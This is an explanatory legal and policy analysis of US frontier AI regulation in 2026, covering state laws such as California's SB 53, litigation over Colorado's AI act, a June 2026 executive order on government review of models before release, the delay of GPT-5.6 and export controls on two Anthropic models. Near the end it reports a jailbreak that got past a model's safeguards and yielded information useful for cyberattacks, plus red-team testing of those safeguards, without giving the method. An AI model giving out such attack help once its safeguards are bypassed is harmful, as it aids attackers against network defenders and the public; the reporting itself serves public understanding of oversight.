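California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, instead requires each "large frontier developer" to publish its own safety framework. The Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties fall on these large developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have gross annual revenues above $500 million, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

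The developer has to describe there how it "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. A summary by the Governor of California (2025) is slightly stronger, referring to how the company "has incorporated" them. Under the digest's wording, a developer could presumably write that it had considered NIST's framework and preferred something else, but it could not leave the subject out.

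SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the safety framework it has published. A developer that promises in that framework to follow NIST's has therefore made the voluntary text binding on itself, with civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. The FTC can already pursue a broken promise, but it has to show that the promise was deceptive, while California only has to show that the developer broke it. This gives developers a reason to make few promises or word them vaguely.

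*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the idea behind California's SB 53. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it. The report credits SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law more closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

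### Federal guidance in place of a state report

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. A less noticed part of the law lets the office accept compliance with a federal document instead, even if that document is only guidance. The process has four steps:

1. The office adopts a regulation that designates the federal document. Its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to deal with catastrophic risk.
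2. A developer tells the office that it intends to follow the document.
3. The developer then counts as meeting California's reporting duty to the extent that it meets the federal standards.
4. If it fails to meet them, it has violated California law.

California's attorney general could therefore enforce a federal agency's guidance against any developer that had opted in, even if the agency itself had no power to enforce it. NIST's framework would not currently qualify because it sets no deadline for reporting incidents. California does not appear to have designated any document so far.

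### What is in force in December 2026

| Law | How it uses outside standards | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 | Defence for companies that find a violation by internal review and follow NIST's profile or a similar framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Defence, and a yardstick for risk management programmes | Never enforced; its replacement takes over on 1 January 2027 |
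| Colorado SB 26-189 | None | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court order delays enforcement |
| California SB 53 | Duty to publish how the developer uses standards; optional federal guidance for incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publication duty similar to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* confirms the Texas date. Colorado's 2024 act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but lawmakers moved the date to 30 June 2026 in August 2025, according to an update to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024) by the auditing company BABL AI.

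On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, due process, and equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Three days later, with all parties' agreement, the court ordered Weiser not to enforce the act, or any replacement passed in that legislative session, and not to investigate violations of either.

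The legislature passed a replacement in May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it soon after the session ended, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires companies to tell people when automated technology will influence an important decision about them, explain unfavourable results, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The bill dropped the requirement for risk management programmes, as the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon notes in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

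The new act also removed the defence for following NIST's framework. It does not mention NIST, and it has no defence for following any risk framework. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, mistakenly reports that following NIST's framework can still be a defence under the new law.

Read literally, the section repealing the 2024 act takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so the old duties may have technically applied since 30 June. This has little practical effect while the court's order stands. The order covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI can file until 28 days after the final adoption of the state's new rules. If Colorado adopted the rules on 31 December, for instance, xAI could file as late as 28 January, and enforcement could not begin until two weeks after the ruling. The docket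 showed no such motion by mid-November.

### Federal efforts to displace state laws

The Justice Department's intervention in Colorado was part of a wider campaign. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, creating an AI Litigation Task Force, and that a national legislative framework followed in March 2026. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) says the Colorado case appears to be the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the executive order.

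An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Federal law displaces (pre-empts) state law when Congress has legislated or has given an agency the power to do so. Otherwise the government must persuade a court that the state law violates the Constitution, as it is trying to do in Colorado. It argues that Colorado's 2024 act "coerces deployers to engage in demographic-conscious use of AI". The act required companies to watch for and correct results that disfavoured protected groups, before any court had found discrimination. It also exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs.

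If the government wins on this argument, the ruling should not affect California's publication duties or a state's power to cite NIST's framework, because neither depends on race or sex. Some of xAI's own claims could affect more state laws. For example, xAI claims that Colorado is regulating conduct outside its borders, and a developer could make the same argument against almost any state law on AI models.

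The campaign has continued since. In July 2026, a federal proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, although the state had already voted to replace it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August, the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) mentions a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily pre-empt certain state AI laws.

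When Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 in June 2025, he added a statement directing state agencies to protect the state's federal funding if federal law came to prohibit states from enforcing AI rules. A threat to withhold federal money could therefore weaken a state law before any court ruled on it.

### The framework as evidence of reasonable care

A person harmed by an AI system would often sue for negligence, and the state defences do not protect a company from such a suit. Colorado limited its defence to suits by the attorney general, and the Texas defence applies only to the state's own penalty actions. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to act as a reasonably careful company would have, and that this failure caused the harm. NIST's framework could be evidence of how a reasonably careful company would have acted.

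American courts have long allowed evidence of industry practice without treating it as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm off the east coast. Neither had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that judges often consult, says that following a custom is evidence of care and departing from it is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive.

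Suppose a medical chatbot gives a patient a dangerously wrong dose. The patient's expert could testify that NIST's profile recommends testing for confident false answers, and that the company did no such tests. A jury could infer that the company was careless. The company could reply that a pharmacist checked every dose, and that this was safer than testing. Even if the company had followed the whole profile, the patient could still win by showing that a simple upper limit on doses would have prevented the injury.

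In many states, a company that breaks a safety statute has failed to take reasonable care as a matter of law if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Ignoring NIST's advice never automatically has this result.

Following the framework also creates a written record of the risks a company knew about, and an injured person's lawyers can usually demand that record. A memo in which managers accepted the risk of wrong doses would be hard to explain to a jury. A careful company is probably still better off with the records, since without them it would have trouble showing that it had considered the risk at all.

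No decision or complaint from 2025 or 2026 appears to use the framework as a measure of reasonable care. The nearest case is *xAI v. Weiser*, but it concerns whether a statute that cited the framework is constitutional, not whether anyone complied with it.

### Is the framework too vague to apply?

NIST wrote the framework as flexible advice and warns that it is not a checklist. A company could identify a serious risk, document it, accept it and release the product, then claim to have carried out the framework's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The attorney general could conclude from the same records that the company had not managed the risk. If both readings are reasonable, a company cannot know in advance whether it has a defence.

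xAI did complain of vagueness in Colorado, but about the legislature's own terms, such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination", according to Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*. This is not much of an endorsement of NIST's drafting. The framework offered companies a way out of liability, so xAI had little reason to attack it.

The constitutional rule against vague laws protects people from punishment without fair warning. Texas penalises people for breaking a separate prohibition, not for departing from NIST's profile. An unclear profile hurts companies by making the defence less reliable, but it does not make the offence unclear.

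Courts also often apply open standards such as "reasonable care", which has no checklist either and is much less specific than NIST's 200 or so suggested actions. Ohio has had a similar law since 2018, which gives businesses a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if they reasonably conform to NIST's cybersecurity framework or to certain other standards. Ohio's legislature evidently thought such a test workable, but there is too little case law under the statute to show that judges agree.

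The reply is convincing about process, because a judge can tell whether a company had a policy, tested for the relevant risks, kept records and acted on the results. It is much less convincing about whether the company was right to accept a risk, because NIST deliberately left that decision to the company. "Substantially complies" will therefore probably come to mean that a company followed the process, whether or not it reached a sensible conclusion. That may be enough for a defence that also requires the company to have found its own violation, but it would be a poor basis for a general duty to make AI systems safe.

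Independent checks could help somewhat. According to Mills, California passed SB 813 in 2026, a law under which the state certifies organisations to verify companies' safety claims. Such an organisation could develop a consistent view of what adequate testing looks like, but it would still need someone to decide how much risk is too much.

### When NIST rewrites the text

NIST can revise the framework without the public procedure that a regulation requires, although it usually asks for comments. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to revise the main framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. If NIST applied the same instruction to the Generative AI Profile, the change would affect at least three of the profile's 12 risks: harmful bias, information integrity and environmental impact.

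In Texas the change would take effect at once, because the defence refers to the "most recent version" of the profile. A company could stop testing for bias and still substantially comply with the new text. A stricter revision would also apply immediately, because the act has no grace period. It is unclear which version applies if a company breaks the law in January, NIST publishes a new profile in February, and an internal review finds the violation in March. The wording ties compliance to the discovery of the violation, which suggests that the February version applies.

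An open-ended reference like this also raises a constitutional problem. Courts in some states have held that a legislature may adopt another body's existing text but not its future revisions, because adopting those would delegate the power to make law. The Texas defence is less vulnerable to this objection than a criminal law would be, because nobody has to use it and a company that dislikes NIST's new version can follow another recognised framework. If Texas lawmakers disliked the new version, they could amend the law to name a specific edition, but they meet in regular session only every other year, next in January 2027.

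California has more control over the federal texts it accepts. Its emergency services office must withdraw its designation of a federal document that no longer meets the state's conditions. If NIST rewrote its framework, the general publication duty in SB 53 would not change, because the law does not name the framework. The rewrite could still change what a particular developer must do, if that developer had promised to follow whatever version was current.

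If NIST deleted a recommendation from its framework, the deletion would have the least effect in a negligence case. The jury would decide what a careful company would have done at the time, and a plaintiff could show that careful companies kept testing for bias after NIST stopped recommending it.

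## The June 2026 order on government review before release

Texas and California attach consequences to voluntary standards in published statutes, so a company can read in advance what it risks. The federal government has been less open about its approach to new models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to let officials examine their most capable models before release. It sets no penalty for refusing and leaves the details to a framework that the White House has not published. By the end of June, OpenAI had withheld a finished model from the general public at the government's request.

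### What the order sets up

Executive Order 14409 grew out of worries about hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual cyber abilities. The order gave three officials 60 days to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The officials were the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA).

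The benchmarking process measures a model's capability in cyber operations. A model above a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model", but the order does not specify the threshold. It is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials will share it with developers only "as appropriate". A developer therefore has to ask officials whether its model is covered, because it cannot tell from public documents.

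Under the framework, a developer can ask that question while the model is still in development. If the answer is yes, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property. It can also help officials choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

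| Body | Role in the review of new models |
|---|---|
| NSA director | Sets the threshold for a covered frontier model |
| Treasury, War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) | Jointly build the benchmark and the framework |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Consulted on the benchmark, the framework and the threshold |
| Commerce, through NIST's director | Consulted on the benchmark and the framework; not named for the threshold |

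The text in the Federal Register does not mention the US centre. Read literally, it also does not specify who decides whether a particular model passes the threshold.

The 30 days run up to the day the developer plans to give the model to its other trusted partners. News reports often describe the period as a review before public release, which Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out is a mistake. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 March, officials could examine it until 31 March and partners could then use it for three weeks. The public would get it on 21 April, 51 days after the government did.

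The order does not specify what happens if officials find something alarming on day 29. It does not authorize them to extend the window or require the developer to fix the flaw, or even to respond.

The clause ruling out mandatory licensing or preclearance only stops officials from citing this section of the order as their authority to impose them. It does not forbid officials to restrict a model under another law, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and nothing in the order's text prohibited this.

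### Why 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign a nearly identical order on 21 May. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked draft in full. The draft had the same classified benchmark, role for the NSA's director and clause on licensing, but a window of up to 90 days. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls the window the only substantive difference. In a smaller change, the May draft had officials consult NIST's director, while the June order has them consult the Secretary of Commerce through the director, which gives Secretary Lutnick a formal place in the process.

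The White House called off the May ceremony about three hours before its scheduled start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. In the hours before, he had spoken to his adviser David Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The industry was divided, and the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI supported the order.

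Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory. Gizmodo also relays Politico's explanation that the top chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies.

The administration does not seem to have explained publicly why it chose 30 days. The cut from 90 days addresses the complaint about speed. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May draft, doubted that the US centre had the staff for a 90-day window, and cited a recent three-month period in which developers had released six models. At that rate, about six models would be under review at any time with a 90-day window, and about two with a 30-day one. But the cut does not address Sacks's other worry, that voluntary review could become compulsory, since that can happen as easily with a short review as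 with a long one.

Some of Trump's supporters, including Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives, had urged him to sign the order and to require testing of advanced models. The timing suggests that a shorter window may have let him give them some oversight without the part that would have cost the industry the most.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the text with a larger group of companies. Forlini (2026), reporting for Fortune that day, called it the "current draft", so it may not have been quite final. Fortune (2026) later reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

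The administration has no plan to publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and outside observers had expected to see the details. A White House official told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

Most of what is known comes from people briefed on the August meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). By their account:

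- The framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It defines neither phrase clearly.
- It excludes open models, and says that nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the 30 days, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
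- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office is in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final product.

If this is accurate, the framework departs from the order in two ways. The order's threshold concerns only cyber abilities, while "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. The order also does not distinguish between open and closed models. The framework's exclusion of open models spares their developers a delay, but it leaves out the models for which review before release matters most, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

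In July, the Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials set narrow criteria, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It added that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems a target. Participating companies might face awkward questions about their training data and the results of their own safety tests.

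The secrecy also affects competition. A company that has read the framework can plan its launches around it, while a newcomer cannot tell whether its next model would be covered. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes this criticism and reports that a coalition of left and right groups wants the text published. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes similar uncertainty about the trusted partners programme, which companies badly want to join but do not understand.

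The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the policy under the Freedom of Information Act, sued, and received 132 pages in September. It shared them with the AI critic Gary Marcus, who wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the revelation was "very partly" complete. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, listed the unanswered questions in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), including whether companies that take part may still share their models with foreign governments.

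No official or company appears to have named a model that went through the framework. That is weak evidence that no developer has used it, because the benchmark is classified and the order provides for nondisclosure terms.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

The best-documented case of government review before release took place before the framework existed. OpenAI had said in early June that it would comply with the new order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*), and had also shown the White House what its next model, GPT-5.6, could do.

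On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing one unnamed source, reports that the request to limit the release came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

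OpenAI confirmed on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, it was limiting the first release to a few trusted partners, whose participation it had "shared with the government". The law firm Steptoe put the group at about 20 organisations. Altman called the limited release "bad news" on social media and said that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI's public wording suggests that it only told officials who was on the list. But Altman had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026), which cites The Information. Axios and Steptoe describe the partners as approved by the government or the White House, which fits the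 staff memo better than the public statement.

None of these accounts names a legal authority for the request. Officials still had more than a month to design the framework, and the order would not have let them demand a delay anyway. The two offices that made the request advise the president and coordinate policy, but do not license products. Lutnick's department does have power over exports, and had used it against Anthropic less than two weeks earlier.

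Testing did less to cause the delay than to end it. Axios' source said that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results made the comparison reasonable. On one test of exploiting software flaws, the model was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much output. But in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not complete a working attack by itself.

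The US centre then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that the model would go on general release two days later, 13 days after the preview began. The centre's results do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether they persuaded officials or whether the testing only gave officials time to decide.

A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". In a statement added to *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. This is correct as a description of the law, but harder to reconcile with Lutnick's wish for all the relevant agencies to have "approved" the model.

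### When a request becomes a threat

Officials may ask a company for almost anything and try hard to persuade it, but the First Amendment bars them from using threats to suppress speech they could not lawfully ban. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) and applied it again in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024).

In the first case, Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission could not ban a book or punish a bookseller. It sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited distributors to ask what they had done about the listed books. One distributor stopped selling them and returned its unsold copies. The state argued that the distributor had acted voluntarily,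 but the Court disagreed, because people do not lightly ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution, and it held the system unconstitutional.

The second case concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York. After a school shooting in 2018, she allegedly told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, sued. All nine justices agreed that its allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. A plaintiff must show conduct that a reasonable person could, in context, understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

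Courts consider four factors, none of which is decisive alone. On the public evidence, a case over GPT-5.6 would be much weaker than the NRA's.

| Factor | *NRA v. Vullo*, as alleged | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Public letters urging insurers to reconsider ties, and a private offer of leniency | A request, in words that are not public |
| Power over the company | Vullo could investigate and fine insurers | The two White House offices had none; the Commerce Department could restrict exports |
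| How the company understood it | Lloyd's agreed to cut its ties | OpenAI complied reluctantly; its statement mentions no threat |
| Mention of consequences | Leniency for those who cooperated | None reported |

Besides pressure, OpenAI would have to prove that releasing a model is speech and that officials wanted to suppress that speech. Some federal appeals courts have treated computer code as speech, but it is unsettled whether the same protection covers access to an AI model. On the second point, the government would reply that it was worried about hacking, not about any opinion in the model's output. A developer would have a much better case if officials had made a release depend on changing the model's political answers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that this could happen in secret, but there is no evidence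 that it happened here.

Instead of making a speech claim, a developer could argue that officials had exceeded their powers. But a request would probably not count as final agency action, because it leaves the developer's legal rights unchanged. The White House's statement would also help the government, since a company that needed no permission cannot easily claim that officials withheld it. Developers that wanted to refuse later requests could cite the same statement.

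Proving causation would be a further obstacle for OpenAI's customers. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people who blamed federal pressure for the removal of their social media posts could not sue, because they had not shown that the government, rather than the companies' own policies, was likely to cause them future harm. A business that missed out on GPT-5.6 would have to prove that OpenAI would have served it if officials had not intervened. Altman's post would help, but OpenAI would have good reason to stay out of the dispute.

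### Why comply

Even a developer with a strong case might not sue. The restriction on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, and a court would probably have needed longer than that to decide whether to lift it. Damages would also be hard to recover. The statute the NRA sued under covers state officials, not federal ones, and the Supreme Court has refused to allow damages claims against federal officers for retaliating against speech. Even though the NRA won, an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

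Developers also have a continuing relationship with the federal government to protect. It is a major customer for many of them, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Officials also help choose the trusted partners, and the government has compulsory powers it could use, including export controls and the Defense Production Act. A company's lawyers would consider these powers even if no one mentioned them.

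OpenAI gave a simpler reason for cooperating, which was that it was the "strongest path to broader availability" within weeks. It also said that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and network defenders. Broader availability did follow within weeks. But a company that felt threatened and did not want to make matters worse would say the same thing, so the statement does not show whether OpenAI acted freely.

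### Opt-in service or approval without a statute

On the favourable reading, the order lets developers learn early whether a model worries the government, on terms that protect their secrets, and lets banks and hospitals repair their systems before criminals get the same model. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that if such a process were blocked, officials would still seek access, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case.

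The delay of GPT-5.6 somewhat supports this argument. Officials improvised it without published criteria or a time limit because they had not yet built the process the order called for. But Frazier and Rozenshtein also wanted rules that companies and the public could contest, and a secret framework does not provide them. A developer that has read the framework may be able to hold officials to the 30 days in private, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials are following it.

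The Center for American Progress sees the same events as a licensing system that Congress never authorised. In its view, the government now sets the standards, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public can use a model. It treats the export restrictions on Anthropic as an implied threat to every other developer. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) is more restrained but also describes the order as voluntary only "in form", with mandatory implications.

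The argument about an implied threat is plausible but incomplete. OpenAI had supported the May draft, promised in early June to comply, and begun working with officials on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic withdrew its models. Fear of the same treatment may have made OpenAI more willing to accept the delay, but it does not explain why the company was already cooperating.

| Question | The order and its framework | The GPT-5.6 request |
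|---|---|---|
| Who issued it? | The president; then the officials he named | Two White House offices, according to one source |
| Who had to act? | Agencies had to build the process; no developer had to join | Nobody |
| Under what authority? | The president's power to direct agencies | None that anyone has named |
| What was the penalty? | None | None stated |
| Who could undo it? | This president or a later one | The officials who made it; OpenAI could have refused |

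A licensing system also punishes those who release a product without permission, and no such punishment is on record under the order. The order itself is therefore voluntary. But the GPT-5.6 release came closer to government approval than the White House admits, because a company with a finished product waited until officials were satisfied. A developer that declined a similar request and released its model anyway would be better evidence of whether companies can refuse, but no such case has been made public.

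## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it shut both models down for everyone. The order carried civil and criminal penalties, but it depended on a reading of export law that no court has tested.

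### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, relying on safeguards to make it safe enough for the public. Fable 5 is a limited version of Mythos 5, a model whose hacking abilities had led the company to tightly restrict access, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak that got past some of those safeguards and could give users information useful in a cyberattack. Amazon notified Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else.

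Officials spent hours early on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said that on a 1 p.m. call the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and did not explain the threat. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

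### How a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually publishes lists of the items and foreign buyers it restricts. It can also send an is-informed letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a named item and takes effect immediately. The bureau has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

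Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which is part of the 2018 act and concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. As published by FindLaw, the section allows interim controls, which the department can impose simply by telling a company that it needs a licence.

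The other ground is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which lets the bureau require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence bodies in China, Russia or certain other countries. The bureau created these controls in January 2021 through *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021).

Lutnick wrote that officials feared this kind of diversion, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the letter. Both accounts can be true if he repeated the regulation's test without supporting facts.

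The letter led to a complete shutdown in four steps:

1. It required a licence for any export of either model, including a "deemed export". In export law, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country.
2. Foreign nationals here are people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. A Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa was therefore covered, but a Canadian colleague with permanent residence was not.
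3. Anthropic did not know its users' immigration status. It could have blocked connections from abroad, but this would not have stopped the engineer in Seattle.
4. Applying for licences offered little hope, because under 744.22 the bureau starts from a presumption that it will refuse them.

Anthropic also had good reason not to guess. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, and some export violations carry strict liability, so a company can be liable even if it did not know it was breaking the rules. The D.C. Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Commerce Department's use of strict liability against the delivery company FedEx for aiding other people's violations. The act's maximum civil penalty is $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. If Anthropic missed 1,000 foreign users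 and a court counted each as a violation, the company could owe $300 million.

### Lifting the order

Officials from the US centre took part in talks with Anthropic on 15 June, but the talks ended without agreement. According to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, the Commerce Department was willing to restore Fable if Anthropic resolved the jailbreak concerns, but the two sides disagreed about whether those concerns were valid.

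On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 only. Anthropic could now supply it to the organisations on a list attached to his letter, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Quartz (2026) reported that the list included roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick removed the licence requirement for these recipients rather than granting a licence, though reports described this as clearance or approval. The bureau therefore did not have to process applications or overcome its own presumption of denial. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

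Four days later Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his explanation, which refers to the bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Anthropic had added safeguards by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026).

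Anthropic gave three undertakings in return, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

- to look for security risks proactively and deal with them;
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

The undertaking on future models goes further than the 12 June order, which covered only two models. The undertaking is also vague, because neither side has published the protocols and it is unclear whether Anthropic could release a model before agreeing on them with officials. Anthropic's promises are voluntary in form, but Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose restrictions if Anthropic did not keep them or if circumstances changed.

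At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, replied that companies now know his bureau can restrict the spread of their models if they bypass the process in the 2 June executive order, S&P Global (2026) reported. He spoke after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, so his words cannot have influenced its decision to delay the model. But they make it harder to describe the 2 June order as purely voluntary for developers that now refuse to take part.

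### What the US centre had tested

In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic's staff worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations to attack Fable's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company did not name the American testers. Transformer's reporting suggests they included the US centre, but the centre does not appear to have published its results.

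CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, described Fable as "reviewed and cleared by the government before launch". The word "cleared" is misleading because the centre had no power to clear a model, and a test that finds no universal jailbreak does not rule out narrower ones.

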